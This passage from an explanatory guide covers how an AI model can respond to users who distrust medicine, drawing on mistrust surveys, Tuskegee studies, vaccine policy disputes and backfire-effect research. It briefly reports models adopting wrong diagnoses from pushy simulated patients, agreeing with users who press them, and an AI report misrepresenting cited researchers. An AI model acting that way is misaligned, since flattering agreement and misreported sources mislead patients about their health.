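| Medical Mistrust Index | Suspicion of healthcare organisations | "When healthcare organizations make mistakes, they usually cover it up" |
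| Parent Attitudes about Childhood Vaccines | Past delays and refusals, worries about safety, and general trust | Whether the parent has ever delayed a shot for reasons other than illness or allergy |
| 5C scale | Five influences on whether people get vaccinated | "It is inconvenient to receive vaccinations" |

Researchers developed the group-based scale to study breast cancer screening and treatment among Black and Latina women, according to *Measuring research mistrust in adolescents and adults*. *Psychometric properties of the adapted measles vaccine hesitancy scale in Sudan* describes the parent survey, which has 15 questions and a score from 0 to 100. Researchers commonly count a parent who scores 50 or more as hesitant, as in *Vaccine Hesitancy Among Parents in Croatia* (2026).

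A person can score high on one of these scales without being mistaken. *Pilot evaluation of the Health Organization and System Trustworthiness scale* reproduces the Medical Mistrust Index, which includes an item on whether healthcare organisations have sometimes deceived or misled patients. They have, so a well-informed person should agree.

The 5C scale covers reasons that have little to do with distrust. Betsch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Beyond confidence* because earlier measures concentrated on confidence in vaccines and in the system that delivers them. They added complacency (not seeing the disease as a threat), constraints (practical or psychological obstacles), calculation (searching extensively for information) and collective responsibility (willingness to protect others). *Changes in attitudes to vaccination as a result of the COVID-19 pandemic* quotes the item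 about inconvenience, which measures constraints. A parent who sounds angry at the system may mostly need an appointment outside working hours.

Researchers use these questionnaires to compare groups, and an assistant shouldn't work through one with a user. They are more useful as a reminder of what to listen for.

### Tuskegee and its disputed effects

The man in Alabama is thinking of the best-known abuse in American medical research. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service followed 399 Black men with syphilis and told them it had come to cure "bad blood". Its researchers withheld penicillin even after it became widely available in the 1940s. By the time the study ended in 1972, 128 of the men had died of syphilis or related complications, and 40 wives and 19 children had caught the disease, according to KFF Health News' *Stop Blaming Tuskegee, Critics Say*.

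In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) tried to measure how the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee study affected Black men who had not been in it. They expected the largest effect on men who resembled the victims and lived near them, so they compared older Black men with other groups, before and after the disclosure, and checked whether any gap widened more in places nearer the victims. They found that medical mistrust and deaths rose among older Black men, while visits to doctors and hospitals fell. They estimated that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

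With this design, any other change after 1972 that hit older Black men near Tuskegee harder than other people, such as the loss of local jobs, could produce the same pattern. Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, re-examined the data and found no credible evidence that the study had raised Black men's mortality. Kaestner still considers it plausible that Tuskegee created mistrust. An assistant can therefore treat Tuskegee as a good reason for wariness, but shouldn't present the 1.5-year estimate as settled.

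The epidemiologist Ralph Katz led a team that spent 14 years studying attitudes to medical research, mainly by surveying thousands of people in seven cities. The team's questionnaire measured how likely people were to take part in research and how much they feared being used as guinea pigs (Claudio 2007, *Environmental Justice*). KFF Health News reports that Black respondents were twice as wary as white ones but equally willing to take part, and that knowing about Tuskegee made no difference to willingness. These findings don't directly contradict Alsan and Wanamaker, who studied ordinary medical care in the years after the disclosure, but they make it risky to assume that Tuskegee explains a Black person's hesitancy today.

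Some critics go further and say that the focus on Tuskegee excuses today's health system. "We make these assumptions that it's Tuskegee," Karen Lincoln, a professor of social work at the University of Southern California, told KFF Health News. "We don't ask people." She said the study rarely came up when she talked to Black seniors in Los Angeles about the Covid vaccine. They talked about doctors who dismissed their concerns and nurses who answered white roommates' call buttons more often than theirs.

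Many of the seniors wanted the vaccine and couldn't get it. The first mass-vaccination sites in the area were hard to reach from Black neighbourhoods without a car. Three months into the rollout, Black people made up about 3% of vaccinated Californians but 6.2% of the state's Covid deaths. An assistant that assumed these seniors distrusted medicine because of its history would have apologised for the Tuskegee syphilis study instead of helping them find a clinic they could reach by bus.

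### Patients whom doctors didn't believe

Patients seem more likely to feel dismissed than to believe that doctors can't be trusted at all. *Medical Mistrust Among Black Patients with Serious Illness* gave the group-based scale to 72 patients, who rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their ratings averaged 3.4 for the statement that doctors and other health workers don't take their group's medical complaints seriously, and 2.7 for the statement that people in their group cannot trust doctors and other health workers.

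The share of patients who feel dismissed varies widely between surveys. In *Black parents' views and understanding of prenatal genetic testing*, a small UK survey from 2026, 76.4% of respondents agreed that health professionals don't take their group's complaints seriously, and 44.5% reported that they had been treated unfairly themselves. In *Understanding Black Women's Lived Experiences of Medical Mistrust and Trust*, about a quarter of women said the same about complaints when asked about reproductive care. These surveys record what patients believe, so they can't show how often doctors dismissed someone with a real illness.

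The woman with pelvic pain could easily be one of those patients. Endometriosis is a common cause of such pain, it often doesn't show up on a scan, and many women wait years for a diagnosis. An assistant can accept her account of what happened without accepting every conclusion she draws from it. That distinction matters especially with patients like her, because the models that Manoranjan and colleagues tested were most likely to adopt a wrong diagnosis when the simulated patient had a history of being dismissed.

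### What changed when patients met a doctor

In a trial in Oakland, California, patients' decisions depended much more on the conversation with the doctor than on their first impression of him. Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (*Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, 2019) recruited Black men at barbershops and flea markets and offered them a free health screening. A computer randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, six of them Black. The man saw the doctor's photo on a tablet and chose the services he wanted, then met the doctor and could change his mind. In all, 637 men completed the study.

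When the men had seen only a photo of their doctor, the doctor's race had no effect on which services they chose. After the meeting, men with a Black doctor were 18 percentage points more likely to take up preventive services than men with a non-Black doctor. The difference was 26 points for cholesterol tests and 20 for diabetes tests, both of which need a finger prick. Alsan and colleagues think better communication is the most likely explanation. Men with Black doctors also seemed more likely to bring up other health matters, though that estimate was imprecise.

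The trial was about preventive care and offers only limited evidence about distrust. The most distrustful men seemed to benefit more from seeing a Black doctor, but only 50 men said they didn't trust doctors at all. The result also doesn't imply that an assistant should imitate a user's background or way of speaking. An assistant has no race, and pretending to have one would be deceptive.

One patient refused a flu shot out of "fear of being experimented on". He was taking part in an experiment, as Alsan's team acknowledges, though his reason sounds like a conspiracy theory. A doctor who asked what he meant could have explained which part was the experiment and that the flu shot was ordinary.

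### An open question, a restatement and a check

The assistant asks one open question, restates the answer in a sentence or two, and checks that it has understood. If the woman with pelvic pain asks for herbs because "doctors are useless", it could ask, "What happened when you saw them?" After she explains, it could say, "So all five said your tests were normal, and nobody told you what to do about the pain. Is that right, or is something else putting you off going back?" Counsellors train in this kind of restatement, which they call reflective listening.

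The assistant should ask an open question, because offering a list of reasons gives misleading answers. In two UK samples totalling 1,250 people, Holford, Fasce and colleagues found that people who agreed with one argument against vaccines tended to agree with all the others, even when the arguments reflected different underlying motives. If an assistant asks, "Is it safety, the money or the government?", many users will say yes to all three. Holford's team suggests that the arguments people come up with themselves may reveal more about their motives than the ones they endorse, though the study didn't test this.

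The same finding is a reason to ask whether anything else is putting the user off. If people hold many objections at once, answering one may only bring up the next.

A more serious objection to the whole procedure is that people don't always know why they believe things. Hornsey and Fielding acknowledge this, and they advise communicators to address the unspoken motive instead of debating the stated one. That may be good advice for a public campaign, but in a private conversation it could lead the assistant to guess at a motive and ignore what the user has just said. The assistant should probably take the stated reason seriously and change course if later messages suggest a different one.

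### How much to ask, and when to answer first

The assistant should usually ask only one question before it offers something useful, though this is a judgement and not a research finding. A second question is justified if the answer would change the advice. For example, the assistant might ask the man who wants herbs instead of chemotherapy whether his doctors have given him a deadline for deciding. If a user asks something factual, such as whether two drugs interact, the assistant should answer before asking its own question. If a user ignores the question or says "I don't have to explain myself", the assistant shouldn't ask again. It can give its best short answer and say that the user is welcome to tell it more.

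When a situation is urgent, the assistant should deal with it before asking why the user distrusts medicine. If the parent mentions that a child at daycare has measles, the assistant should say at once that an MMR dose within 72 hours of exposure can still prevent the disease or make it milder, and that the parent should phone a clinic now. If someone has trouble breathing or has suddenly stopped an anti-seizure drug, the assistant should limit any questions to symptoms and safety.

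Asking can also go wrong when there is no emergency. Five questions in a row feel like an interrogation, especially to someone who has already repeated their story to several doctors. Diagnosing the user is worse. Nobody will feel understood when told "It sounds as if you have a conspiratorial mindset", even if a questionnaire might support it. "I can tell this comes from fear" is gentler, but it also tells users what they feel instead of asking them.

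The third mistake is to infer the reason for a user's distrust from who the user is. Suppose one in five distrustful Black users has Tuskegee in mind (an invented figure). An assistant that brings it up with all of them would be wrong four times out of five, and would show those users that it was replying to their race. Religion and politics are poor guides too. Among 590 people in Britain, Holford and colleagues found a socially conservative, religious group that opposed vaccines, but also a religious group and a conservative group that favoured them. A user's ancestry or age may still matter for medical reasons, such as the risk of an inherited disease.

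### The first reply to the parent

The parent who wrote that the CDC lied and the pediatrician gets bonuses also demanded, "Tell me I'm right." An assistant that replied only with a question would be dodging, and the parent might take its silence for agreement. A long explanation of measles would answer a concern the parent hasn't raised. A reasonable first reply gives a short answer and then asks:

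> I can't tell you that skipping the MMR is the right call, because measles is much more dangerous to a one-year-old than the vaccine. It's your decision, though, and I'm happy to go through what the CDC said about Covid and how pediatricians are paid. What made you decide against this particular shot?

The disagreement in the first sentence may annoy the parent, but the parent asked a direct question and the child's health depends on the answer. The assistant doesn't yet accept or reject either claim about institutions. It asks about "this particular shot" because anger at the CDC doesn't explain why the parent is refusing the MMR.

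Suppose the parent answers, "My nephew stopped talking right after his." The distrust now looks secondary to a fear about autism, based on something the family saw, so defending the CDC wouldn't address it. The next reply should acknowledge how frightening that was, and then explain what researchers found when they tested whether vaccines cause autism.

The parent might instead write, "They told us the Covid shot would stop us catching it. Why would I believe them about this one?" Here the main issue is the CDC's record. The assistant has to address that record before saying much about measles, and any evidence it gives should come from sources the parent can accept without trusting the CDC.

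Or the answer might be, "Last time two nurses held him down and he screamed for an hour." The refusal may then have little to do with the CDC or the bonuses. The parent needs practical suggestions, such as holding the child on their lap, asking about numbing cream and telling the clinic beforehand what happened. The assistant can also mention that the combined vaccine takes one injection per dose, while the separate shots that the president's order recommends would take three.

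## Admitting medicine's real failures and choosing sources the user can check

An assistant can agree with a user about an institution and disagree about a treatment in the same reply, by judging each claim on its own evidence. "The CDC lied to us about Covid" is a claim about conduct, so the evidence is what officials said, when they said it and what they knew. Whether the MMR vaccine is safe for a one-year-old is a medical question, and answering it takes studies that compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children.

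A user's claim about a drug can be true even if their claim about an institution is false, and the reverse. Suppose a user writes that the FDA is hiding the fact that acetaminophen can destroy the liver. The user is right about the drug, since overdoses do cause liver failure, but wrong about the FDA, which requires a warning on the label. Someone who says that the makers of OxyContin lied about addiction is right about both the drug and the company, since a company in the Purdue group pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading people about how addictive the painkiller was. The assistant can't assume that distrustful users are usually right about institutions and wrong about medicine.

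The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, distinguishes the trust people give from the trustworthiness of the person or institution that receives it, which O'Neill breaks down into honesty, competence and reliability. O'Neill argues that simply aiming for more trust is a mistake, because trusting the untrustworthy does harm. People should trust some parties on some matters and refuse to trust others, and they need evidence they can assess to do this well. On this view, an assistant should help the parent work out whom to believe about measles, but it has no duty to restore the parent's faith in the CDC.

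### From "they lied" to "it's unsafe"

Suppose the parent says, "They told us the Covid shot would stop us catching it. Why would I believe them about this one?" Spelled out, the full argument against the MMR vaccine would run like this:

1. The CDC said something false about the Covid vaccines.
2. It knew that this was false.
3. It would therefore probably also mislead people about the MMR.
4. The only reason to think the MMR is safe is that the CDC says so.
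5. So there is no reason to think the MMR is safe.
6. So the MMR is unsafe.

The first premise is true of some statements by officials. The second is harder to establish, because people often say false things they believe. The third has some force if the same people have the same motives, but the CDC staff who dealt with Covid in 2021 are not the researchers who have studied measles vaccines since the 1960s. The fourth is false, and without it the fifth doesn't follow. The last step would fail even if everything before it were true, because having no reason to believe something is safe is not a reason to believe it is dangerous.

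To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the parent starts at 1 to 1 odds that the vaccine is safe, and thinks the CDC is 19 times as likely to call a vaccine safe when it is as when it isn't. The CDC's assurance then raises the odds to 19 to 1, or 95%. If the parent decides that the CDC would call any vaccine safe, its assurance is no longer evidence and the odds return to 1 to 1. Now suppose a Danish team that doesn't answer to the CDC gets a result that is ten times as likely if the vaccine is safe as if it isn't. The odds rise to 10 to 1, or 91%, whether or not the CDC is honest. Equally strong evidence from a second team would raise them to 100 to 1, as long as that team used different data and wasn't prone to the same errors.

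Past dishonesty matters most when the institution that lied also holds the only evidence. If a drug company hid bad results for one painkiller, a patient has good reason to doubt its unpublished trials of the next one. A parent might point out that Merck, which makes one of the two MMR vaccines sold in the United States, also sold Vioxx, an arthritis drug it withdrew in 2004 because of heart risks. That is a fair reason to give less weight to Merck's own studies, but it has little bearing on other researchers' studies of measles vaccines from several manufacturers.

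The man in Alabama who turned down a clinical trial would have to rely partly on the people running it, because a new trial has little independent evidence behind it. An assistant could help him find out who those people are, who oversees them and whether he could leave at any time.

### What candour does to trust

Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks seems to reduce acceptance some now but build some trust. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague messages with specific ones that disclosed either good or bad features of a vaccine. The researchers registered their plans in advance and recruited more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

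Specific bad news about the vaccine made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories. An assistant that glosses over side effects would therefore risk losing the parent's trust and probably gain nothing.

The researchers argue that openness protects long-term trust, which people will need when they are due for another dose or the next health crisis comes. This is plausible, but their survey measured only current trust and willingness to be vaccinated, and they did not track trust over the following years or actual uptake. Candour probably has a smaller downside for the MMR than it had for a new Covid vaccine, because an honest account of a vaccine with a 50-year record contains much more good news.

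In April 2021, researchers in a British trial took messages written to persuade people to get a Covid vaccine and rewrote them to set out the benefits, risks, uncertainties and quality of the evidence. UK adults found the balanced version no less trustworthy than the persuasive one, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Those who began with neutral or negative views of the vaccine, the group most like distrustful users, found the balanced version slightly more trustworthy.

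Research on "two-sided" messages, which mention the case against the speaker's position as well as the case for it, suggests how an assistant should admit medicine's failures. In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined about 100 studies that compared them with one-sided messages. Two-sided messages were slightly more persuasive if they answered the opposing points. Outside advertising, they were slightly less persuasive if they left those points unanswered. By analogy, an assistant that agrees with a parent that officials oversold the Covid vaccines should go on to explain what that does and doesn't imply about the MMR vaccine. If it stops at the admission, the parent may take it as support for refusing the MMR.

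### Whether admissions feed distrust

Some people in public health worry that every admission helps opponents of vaccination. Petersen's results partly support this worry, since bad news did lower acceptance. *Deliberation, context, emotion and trust*, a German study that interviewed adults about their vaccination decisions, also reports that people react sensitively to unsettling messages about side effects. It still recommends honesty as a way to keep or regain trust.

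Evasion can spread distrust too. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35% of them said the way scientists and politicians had talked about Covid made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand and about 61% said key information was missing. People aren't always good judges of why their opinions changed, and someone who already disliked vaccines might blame the officials afterwards. But the parent is taking the same step from Covid to other vaccines.

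The objection also matters less in a private conversation than in a public campaign. A campaign that mentions a scandal tells many people about it for the first time, but the parent brought up the CDC's record unprompted. Confirming the true part gives the parent no new reason for distrust, and denying it would show that the assistant is ignorant or partisan.

For the same reason, an assistant shouldn't volunteer a list of medical scandals. It should confirm the failures the user raises and mention others only if they affect the decision. But a parent needs to know about side effects whether or not they ask. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that some advocates consider transparency about vaccines an ethical imperative, whatever its effect on uptake. Vaccination is an invasive procedure with small but known risks, and some countries require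 informed consent for it.

A bigger danger for AI systems is conceding too much. A model trained to admit medicine's failures may also admit failures that never happened, since models already tend to agree with users who press them. Claims about institutions need evidence just as medical claims do, so if the parent wrote that the CDC had confessed to faking its measles figures, the assistant should say that no such confession exists.

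### When official bodies disagree

An assistant can no longer answer most American vaccine questions by citing the CDC, though this worked for decades. The agency has changed its position on some questions without new evidence, and courts and medical societies have opposed it.

In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The page had stated unequivocally that studies show no link, and the change stunned the agency's own scientists, according to *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025), an article from the partisan outlet National Memo. The new text said that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim because studies had not ruled out the possibility. By that standard nothing could be called safe, since no study can rule out every possible harm. The agency changed the page again in July 2026 but kept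 the statement that the claim isn't evidence-based, according to Funk (2026) in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has been conducting his own research out of public view, but by August it had produced no evidence linking vaccines to autism, according to Seitz and Armour (2026) in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*.

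*What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) describes how the US childhood vaccine schedule changed and then changed back. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for all children from 17 to 11, dropping those for Covid, flu, hepatitis A, hepatitis B, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) and rotavirus. A federal judge blocked the cut in March. President Trump's executive order of 10 August called for similar changes, but an executive order isn't a law and can't change the schedule by itself. When Mosbergen wrote two days later, the July 2025 schedule was still in force, with routine vaccines for 16 diseases.

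The same ruling, which Judge Brian Murphy issued on 16 March, disabled the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. Murphy found that Kennedy, who had replaced all 17 members, had broken a law requiring balanced advisory panels. Murphy blocked 13 of the appointees and set aside votes by the new committee, including one to downgrade the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns. The government appealed only the decision on the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). At a hearing on 6 October, some of the appeals judges doubted that Murphy had justified blocking them. The committee had not met since the ruling.

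Medical societies now publish their own recommendations. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), one of the groups that sued, recommends Covid vaccines for all children aged 6 to 23 months, while the federal schedule leaves the decision to a discussion between family and clinician. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many pediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC for information, and that some have started writing their own.

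All this should worry the parent less than it seems to. The measles vaccine stayed on the CDC's list after the January cut, and it is on the AAP's list too. Even Trump's order recommends protection against measles, though in a separate shot. *Doctors say Trump's vaccine order will raise fears* (Ungar, 2026) reports that Trump justified splitting the combined shot by suggesting it could be "lethal", and that doctors answered that rigorous studies and years of safety tracking have found it very safe. Separate measles shots had been off the American market for years when Trump signed the order, so a parent who waits for one could leave the child unprotected for a long time.

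An assistant should report such a dispute by naming the bodies, giving dates and saying exactly what they disagree about. Saying only that "experts disagree about childhood vaccines" would be true but would badly mislead this parent.

### A chatbot limited to official sources

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that chooses sources by who published them and promises answers "only from official government sources". The same day, Kennedy told a summit of his Make America Healthy Again movement that AI could "free us from medical tyranny" and give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". For CBS News, the doctor and journalist Céline Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) reports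 that it got some things right and others wrong, and points out that its health answers cite the agencies Kennedy runs.

A chatbot that follows this rule can be no more reliable than the official pages it draws on. Those pages now include the CDC's page on vaccines and autism, which the agency rewrote even though the evidence hasn't changed.

The government can also change what the chatbot will discuss. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the developers built it with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok. At first it contradicted some of Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it then stopped answering certain political questions, which led to speculation that the administration had intervened. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won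 in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that some users got answers while others got refusals. A user who gets no answer from a government or company chatbot can't tell whether the evidence is missing or somebody has changed the instructions.

### Ranking sources by method and independence

A better rule is to ask whether the researchers could have detected a harm if there was one, and whether they were free to report it. For the safety of a long-used vaccine, this gives roughly the following order:

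1. Several large studies that compare vaccinated with unvaccinated people, from different countries and with different funders, or a systematic review that combines them.
2. One such study.
3. A recommendation from an agency or medical society that cites such studies.
4. A recommendation or expert opinion that cites none.
5. Reports of individual cases, which can raise a question but seldom answer it.

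For a new drug, randomised trials would come first, because patients who choose a treatment often differ from those who don't.

Sources can be less independent than they seem. The AAP, the state health departments and the World Health Organization all endorse the MMR, but they have read many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. The AAP also takes donations from vaccine makers, and an assistant should say so if a user asks. A study with its own data helps most. Denmark, for example, keeps national health registers that let researchers follow hundreds of thousands of children without relying on American records.

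The assistant has to apply the rule to every conclusion, welcome or not. If it cited the CDC as an authority in 2024 and dismisses it now only because the agency's conclusions have changed, it is choosing sources by their answers. Under this ranking, the CDC's old page on autism deserved belief because of the studies behind it, and the new page would too if the agency had found good studies pointing the other way.

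A user can object that scientists everywhere share the same training and the same fear of being called anti-vaccine. The objection has some merit, and no ranking of sources fully answers it. An assistant can look for sources that have published findings that embarrass their own side. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research and takes no money from drug companies, has reviewed the MMR vaccine several times. In 2012 its reviewers called the design and reporting of safety outcomes in MMR studies "largely inadequate", though they also found that the vaccine worked. By 2020 their review covered 138 studies and more than 23 million people, and it found no evidence that the vaccine causes autism. A parent who suspects a cover-up might believe reviewers who made that criticism more readily than a leaflet that contains none.

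Users also need to be able to check what the assistant tells them. Joe Riley's AI report cited real researchers but misrepresented their work, and this came to light only because his son emailed two of them. An assistant should cite only documents it has opened or is certain exist. It should give the title and state the finding in a sentence, so that the user can compare it with the document's own summary in a few minutes.

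### What the assistant should say about itself

A chatbot's medical answers come largely from the medicine that some users distrust, even if those users see the chatbot as an outsider. Replying to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the bioethicist Zeke Emanuel told the Associated Press that AI collects what is in the medical literature, so "what you're actually getting is medical expertise". *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's health chatbots were trained on thousands of medical papers and guidelines, with feedback from doctors. If a chatbot agrees with a pediatrician, it was probably trained on the same research, so its agreement adds little evidence.

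AI companies also have a product to sell. Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026) reports Kennedy's account that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him it should be malpractice for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe without checking AI. Altman may believe this, but a user who distrusts pediatricians over bonuses has at least as much reason to be wary of a company that earns money when people ask its product for medical advice.

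In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people learn about an AI's limits, analysing answers from 500 American adults. One group saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The others read a series of cards describing specific risks with examples, and some of these also explained how the models work. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations and answered questions about trust.

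People who had read the cards trusted AI less for health information, averaging 2.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13 in the first group (d = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. But the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Their confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

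Part of the drop in trust may have been a correction, since Zhou and colleagues found that, without the cards, people who understood AI less trusted it more. They didn't test whether anyone became better at telling good answers from bad ones. Their participants were fairly comfortable asking AI about health and hadn't been chosen for distrusting doctors. Someone who trusts neither doctors nor agencies might fall back on social media if they lost trust in the chatbot too.

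The assistant should therefore probably skip the general warning and state a limit the user can act on. It could tell the parent, "A company built me and I can get figures wrong, so you may want to check the review's own summary before you rely on this." Nobody seems to have tested this kind of sentence on distrustful users.

### Checking the parent's two complaints

The parent's complaints about the CDC and the pediatrician's bonuses each contain several claims.

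| Claim | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Officials said the Covid vaccines would stop people catching and spreading the virus | True | In March 2021 the CDC's director said that vaccinated people do not carry the virus. In July, President Biden said that vaccinated people would not get Covid |
| The CDC knew this was false | Not established | Early data did suggest that vaccinated people seldom caught the virus. The CDC softened its director's statement within days, and it changed its mask advice in July after an outbreak in Massachusetts largely among vaccinated people |
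| The Covid vaccines did nothing | False | They greatly reduced severe illness and death, though protection against infection was partial and faded |
| Pediatricians get bonuses for shots | Partly true | Some insurers pay practices extra if enough children are up to date. In 2016, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan offered $400 per fully vaccinated two-year-old to practices that reached its target |
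| Bonuses are the reason doctors recommend the MMR | Unsupported | Doctors also recommend it in countries with very different payment systems |

The complaint about vaccine bonuses deserves more respect than it usually gets. A Michigan practice with 100 eligible two-year-olds could have earned up to $40,000, which is enough to influence how hard a doctor pushes vaccines. Practices must also buy and store the vaccines, so the bonus isn't all profit. An assistant can't know what this pediatrician earns, but the parent can ask the office. But the bonus can't have affected the results of studies by researchers who don't receive it.

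If the parent has explained that the CDC's record is the main reason for refusing, the assistant might reply:

> You're right that officials oversold the Covid vaccines. The CDC's director said vaccinated people don't carry the virus, and the agency had to soften that within days. I don't know of good evidence that officials knew this was wrong, but I understand why you'd want more than their word now. Some insurers do pay practices bonuses for vaccination rates, and you can ask your pediatrician's office whether theirs does. For the MMR, you don't have to rely on the CDC or your pediatrician. Cochrane, a research network that takes no drug company money, reviewed 138 studies from many countries and found that one dose prevents about 95% of measles cases. Fever is a common side effect, and about one child in 3,000 to 4,000 has a seizure from the fever, which is frightening but rarely causes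 lasting harm. Measles is much more dangerous, so I'd recommend the shot. You can check me by searching for "Cochrane MMR" and reading the short summary.

The assistant agrees with the parent only about specific events, without implying that the CDC can never be believed, so this isn't mirroring.

The parent may answer that Cochrane is corrupt too. The assistant can then ask what kind of evidence they would accept, and look for it. If the parent says nothing would change their mind, a longer list of studies is unlikely to help.

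## Correcting a false claim without provoking backlash

An assistant should say plainly that a false medical claim is false, because a correction seldom makes people believe the claim more. Many journalists and health workers learned the opposite in the 2010s, when "the backfire effect" became a standard warning. The warning treated different kinds of backlash as one. Researchers have looked hard for people who become surer of a false claim after a correction, and have rarely found them. There is less evidence on whether corrections make people angry or less willing to follow medical advice, and hardly anyone has measured whether people leave the conversation.

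The parent whose nephew stopped talking after his MMR shot could react in any of these ways. They might accept that the vaccine doesn't cause autism and still refuse it. An assistant that checked only whether their belief had changed would count this as a success.

### How the backfire effect became famous

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) popularized the idea that corrections can backfire. In autumn 2005, Nyhan and Reifler gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article in which President Bush seemed to imply that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction before the US invasion. For some students, the article also described an official report that Iraq had no such stockpiles. Among the 33 conservative students, 64% of those who read this correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 32% of those who didn't. The correction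 seemed to help among the other students, since 13% of those who read it agreed, compared with 22% of those who didn't.

When Nyhan and Reifler ran a modified version with 197 students the next spring, the correction instead made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons existed. They suggested that the war might have mattered less to conservatives by then, or that the new wording might have made a difference. In the same round, a correction about tax cuts did backfire among conservatives.

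Sainani and Nuzzo, statisticians who host the podcast *Normal Curves*, discuss Sainani's reanalysis of the original data. Most of the 2005 backfire came from ten students who called themselves "conservative", five who received the correction and five who didn't. All four "very conservative" students happened to be in the group that didn't receive it.

### Two vaccine experiments in which intention fell

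The more worrying results for an assistant come from studies of vaccine messages. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to read one of four messages about the MMR vaccine or an unrelated text about feeding birds. One message, taken almost word for word from the CDC's website, explained that the evidence doesn't support a link between the vaccine and autism. In *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*, Nyhan and Reifler (2015) ran a similar test on 1,000 adults, using a correction of the myth that the flu vaccine can give people flu.

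Both corrections reduced the false belief, even among the people most wary of vaccines. But those people also became less willing to vaccinate.

| Experiment | Group | Belief, without → with correction | Intention, without → with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2005 | Conservative students | 32% → 64% agree | Not applicable |
| MMR, 2011 | The third of parents least favourable to vaccines | 8.9% → 5.1% strongly agree | 70% → 45% very likely to vaccinate a future child |
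| Flu, 2012 | The quarter of adults most worried about side effects | 70% → 51% think it accurate | 46% → 27% likely to get the vaccine |

The researchers suggest that wary people defended their position by thinking of other objections, though they did not observe this directly in either experiment. If they are right, an assistant that only corrects the autism claim may leave the parent thinking about another worry.

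These numbers warrant some caution. Each message went to only about 120 wary parents in one sample and 80 wary adults in the other. The MMR question was about a hypothetical future child, and nobody checked vaccination records. But the drop appeared in both samples, and in the MMR experiment it was also statistically significant across all parents, so it would be rash to dismiss it.

Frightening parents worked no better than correcting them in the MMR experiment. After a mother's account of her baby's near-fatal measles, more parents thought serious side effects from the vaccine were very likely (13.8%, compared with 7.7%, in the wariest group). Photographs of sick children increased belief that vaccines cause autism. None of the four messages made parents more willing to vaccinate. An assistant that describes a dying child instead of correcting the parent could easily do worse.

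### Failed replications and unreliable questions

*Why the 'Backfire Effect' on Flu Vaccines Might Not Hold*, a summary on a political science data site, reports that Kathryn Haglin repeated the flu experiment in 2017 and didn't reproduce the backfire, and that false beliefs didn't rise. They hadn't risen in the original experiment either, so the drop in intention to vaccinate remains an open question.

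The evidence on belief is much clearer. One project tested corrections on 52 contested issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. Nyhan and Reifler then joined the same researchers to test a correction of a claim Donald Trump had made about crime, and it reduced false beliefs whichever candidate people supported. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) now calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice".

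Poor measurement probably explains many of the reported backfires. Suppose a survey asks people once how strongly they believe a claim, on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone who answers 4 today might answer 6 in three weeks for no particular reason. If that person read a correction in between, it will look as if the correction backfired. Averaging the answers to several questions cancels out much of this noise. In 2020 Briony Swire-Thompson and two colleagues reviewed 31 studies and found that 81% of the reported backfires came from single-question measures, which made up only half of all the measures.

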